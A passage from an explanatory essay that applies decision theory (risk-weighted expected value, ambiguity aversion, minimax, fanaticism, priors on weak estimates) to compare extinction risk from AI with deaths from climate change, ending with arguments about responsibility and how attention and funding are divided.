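All these calculations use some version of expected value, in which a 1% chance of losing 100 lives counts the same as losing one life for certain. The formal version of this rule is still the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but philosophers have challenged how it handles risk, unknown probabilities and unlimited stakes.

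The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative to maximising expected value, in which people may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) explains it with the example of a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take a 50% chance of seeing 100. The gamble has the higher expected value, but choosing the 49 seems reasonable.

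In Buchak's theory, one starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. Each improvement is multiplied by R(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much and R is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. For a moderately cautious person, R(p) might be p^1.5. The dam's worst outcome is 3,600 excess deaths, and there is a 98% chance of avoiding them, so its value is:

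−3,600 + 0.98^1.5 × 3,600 ≈ −107

The dam is now as bad as 107 certain deaths, instead of 72. A small chance of extinction would also count about 1.5 times as much. If Bressler's 83 million climate deaths were certain, the break-even probability of extinction would fall from 1% to about 0.67%. This kind of caution therefore makes AI look worse, but the change is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters.

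Pettigrew shows that the same theory can reverse the case for preventing extinction. Once the lives of future generations are counted, the worst outcome is a billion years in which most people live in misery. Preventing extinction makes both a long happy future and a long miserable one slightly more likely. Pettigrew supposes a chance of one in 100,000 for the happy future and one in ten million for the miserable one. With R(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about one in 32 million and the miserable one about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now matters more, so a cautious person should prefer extinction.

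Pettigrew calls an early version of this conclusion "a little alarming" and leaves open whether to accept it or reject the moral assumptions behind it. According to Mogensen, Buchak has argued that people who choose on behalf of others should be cautious by default, especially in decisions that mostly affect future people, such as those about climate change. If Buchak is right, the problem also applies to people who are not cautious themselves.

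*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that we can't simply defer to future people's attitudes to risk, because our choices affect what those attitudes will be. It adds that even very cautious people could work directly on preventing a miserable future instead of ending humanity. This second reply is convincing as practical advice. Pettigrew's argument also doesn't undermine a plain count of deaths among people alive today, because extinction is the worst possible outcome on that count.

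Some people are instead averse to the chance that their own effort will achieve nothing. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* compares a 99% chance of saving ten people with a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people in expectation, 12 rather than 9.9, but many donors would choose the first. A third option has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,800. It has the highest expected value, 18 lives, but is probably the least attractive. Work on AI safety can resemble this third option, because research meant to make AI safer may also make it more powerful.

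Wanting to make a difference is understandable, but it is a preference about the donor's own role. If 1,000 donors each took the 1% chance on a separate project, they would save about 12,000 people, compared with 9,900 if they all chose the safe option. The argument is weaker for AI because many safety projects depend on the same assumptions and could fail together.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

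In a single study, estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI ran from 0.12% to 20%. People who dislike unknown probabilities like this one more than known ones, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, are *ambiguity-averse*. They may calculate the outcome for the lowest and highest estimates and give more weight to the worse outcome, instead of averaging the estimates.

Caution can make AI research look more or less worthwhile, depending on whether someone wants to guard against a high risk or against achieving little. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, the programme averts 166 million expected deaths, but if it is 0.12%, it averts only one million. Someone who wants to protect the world against the worst estimate will focus on the 166 million, while a donor who wants to be confident of achieving a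 lot will focus on the one million and may prefer to fund bed nets. If it is unclear whether the research works at all, the donor's worst case is that it averts no deaths.

Ambiguity aversion also lets whoever makes the most extreme estimate strongly influence the decision. Adding Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the range would make the worst case almost five times as bad, even if nobody else changed their estimate. A weighted average would change much less if that estimate had a small weight.

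Kemp and colleagues consider expected value alone a poor guide to climate catastrophe for a related reason. They argue in "Climate Endgame" that nobody can assign objective probabilities to the outcomes of extreme warming, so governments also need to know what the worst outcomes would be. They mention the *minimax* rule, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes, as suitable for such problems.

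The advice to study the worst outcomes is sound, but minimax, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores probabilities. It gives a one in a billion chance of disaster as much weight as an even chance, and if every policy leaves some possibility of extinction, it gives no way to choose between them. It also gives no reason to put climate change ahead of AI, since the worst outcome for AI is at least as bad.

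### Are these probabilities too small to matter?

If you decide by multiplying probabilities by stakes, a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can determine your choice. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. You don't believe the promise, but if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call accepting such bets *fanaticism*.

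In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people who always maximize expected utility can end up "poor and on death's door". Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences. One is having to refuse trades that look obviously good. A 99% chance of saving a million people seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion seems better still, and so on. If each trade is an improvement, a long enough chain leads to a tiny chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. Anyone who wants to stop must say at some point that saving a thousand times as many lives does not make up for a slightly lower chance of success. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their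 choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

Anyone who ignores small probabilities also needs a way to decide what counts as one outcome. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that some lotteries consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore. In a lottery with a million different prizes, for example, each prize may have a one-in-a-million chance even though every player wins something. Grouping the prizes solves this case, but the paper argues that some ways of grouping outcomes bring the fanatical conclusions back.

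Whoever is right, a probability of several percent is not tiny in this sense, and people buy fire insurance against smaller risks. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. A 5% risk of extinction is 500 times that threshold, and even the skeptical group's 0.12% is 12 times it.

The reduction from one project may well be tiny, however. A cut of one in 1.8 million is far below Buffon's limit. But ignoring so small a cut would also mean ignoring most individual efforts against climate change, since no single household's emissions are likely to decide whether a famine happens. It makes more sense to apply the limit to everything people do about a danger than to each contribution separately.

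Fanaticism is a much more serious worry when the calculation includes future generations, as in Bostrom's example with 10¹⁶ lives, than when it counts only deaths.

### Estimates with weak support

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a different objection in 2011. Karnofsky argued that people should not take an expected value at face value if the evidence behind it is weak, even if the estimate is unbiased. They should start with a *prior*, meaning what they would expect before seeing the estimate, and move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the adjustment is:

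adjusted value = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = (spread of prior)² / [(spread of prior)² + (error of estimate)²]

Suppose that good programmes typically save 200 people per million dollars, with a spread of 200. A health programme with an estimate of 400 and an error of 100 gets a weight of 0.8, so its adjusted value is 360. An AI safety programme with an estimate of 20,000 and an error of 20,000 gets a weight of about one in 10,000. Its adjusted value is only 202, which is lower than the health programme's even though its original estimate was 50 times higher.

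Karnofsky's warning applies well to calculations like those above, in which someone guesses the effect of a billion dollars on the chance of extinction. People also tend to notice and publicise the projects with the most impressive estimates, and those estimates often have the largest errors.

But the result depends on the bell-shaped prior, which makes a programme that saves 20,000 people per million dollars practically impossible. Such programmes do exist: smallpox eradication cost a few hundred million dollars and saved tens of millions of people. Suppose instead that the typical programme still saves 200 people, but that programmes commonly differ by a factor of ten and the AI estimate could be wrong by the same factor. The adjusted figure is then 2,000, halfway between 200 and 20,000 on a logarithmic scale. This is a tenth of the original estimate, but more than five times the health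 programme's 360. Weak evidence is therefore a good reason to lower an estimate, but not always enough to change how the programmes rank.

### People who are already dying

There is a case for putting climate change first even if its expected death toll is no larger than AI's. Climate change already kills tens of thousands of people a year, even by a partial count that leaves out hunger. Its main cause is known, and engineers can replace a coal-fired power station with equipment that exists today. If a policy fails, emissions data will show it within a few years, whereas no measurement could show that a piece of AI safety research had lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%.

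Another argument concerns responsibility. Carleton and colleagues project that deaths from warming will fall mostly on poor countries, which have emitted little. Thorstad mentions the view that duties to repair past wrongs may take precedence over helping people in the distant future. Someone with that view could accept that expected deaths from AI are higher and still think rich countries should deal with warming first, just as a driver who hits a pedestrian should stop to help before going on to a volunteer shift at a hospital.

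These are good reasons to keep acting on climate change. They are weaker as reasons to neglect AI, because a danger that arrives all at once has no victims until it is too late to help them. Knowing the causes of a problem also doesn't guarantee that an extra dollar spent on it will be effective. The research group Climate Policy Initiative put the world's climate investment at about $1.9 trillion in 2023. Even if spending on catastrophic AI risk had grown a hundredfold since 2020, to $5 billion, it would be less than 0.3% of that. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since much of the climate money buys solar farms and power lines that earn a return, but it suggests that AI safety has taken very little money from climate change so far.

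Attention might be scarcer than money, but two studies found little evidence that concern about one danger pushes out concern about another, as psychologists have proposed in the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues tested this by surveying 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Concern about climate change had declined little, although COVID-19 had filled the news for months. In 2025 Hoes and Gilardi published experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read about AI causing a catastrophe. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation.

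Neither study tested whether fear of AI reduces concern about climate change, and both measured what people say in surveys. Parliamentary time and front-page space are more limited than people's capacity to worry, so the two issues are likely to compete for them to some extent. Still, the available evidence gives little support to the claim that public concern about one danger reduces concern about the other.

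Governments rarely have to choose between tackling climate change and tackling the dangers of advanced AI. Under the cost-benefit test that Shulman and Thornley use, each project needs only to be worth more than it costs, so a government can fund both flood defences and AI safety research without deciding which danger is larger. The projects in each area that offer the least benefit for their cost compete with everything else the government pays for.

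Individuals do have to choose, because nobody can work full time on both AI and climate change. The difference in how much they could contribute to each may matter more than the difference in expected deaths. A talented power grid engineer who would make a mediocre AI researcher should probably keep working on grids, even if AI is ten times as dangerous.
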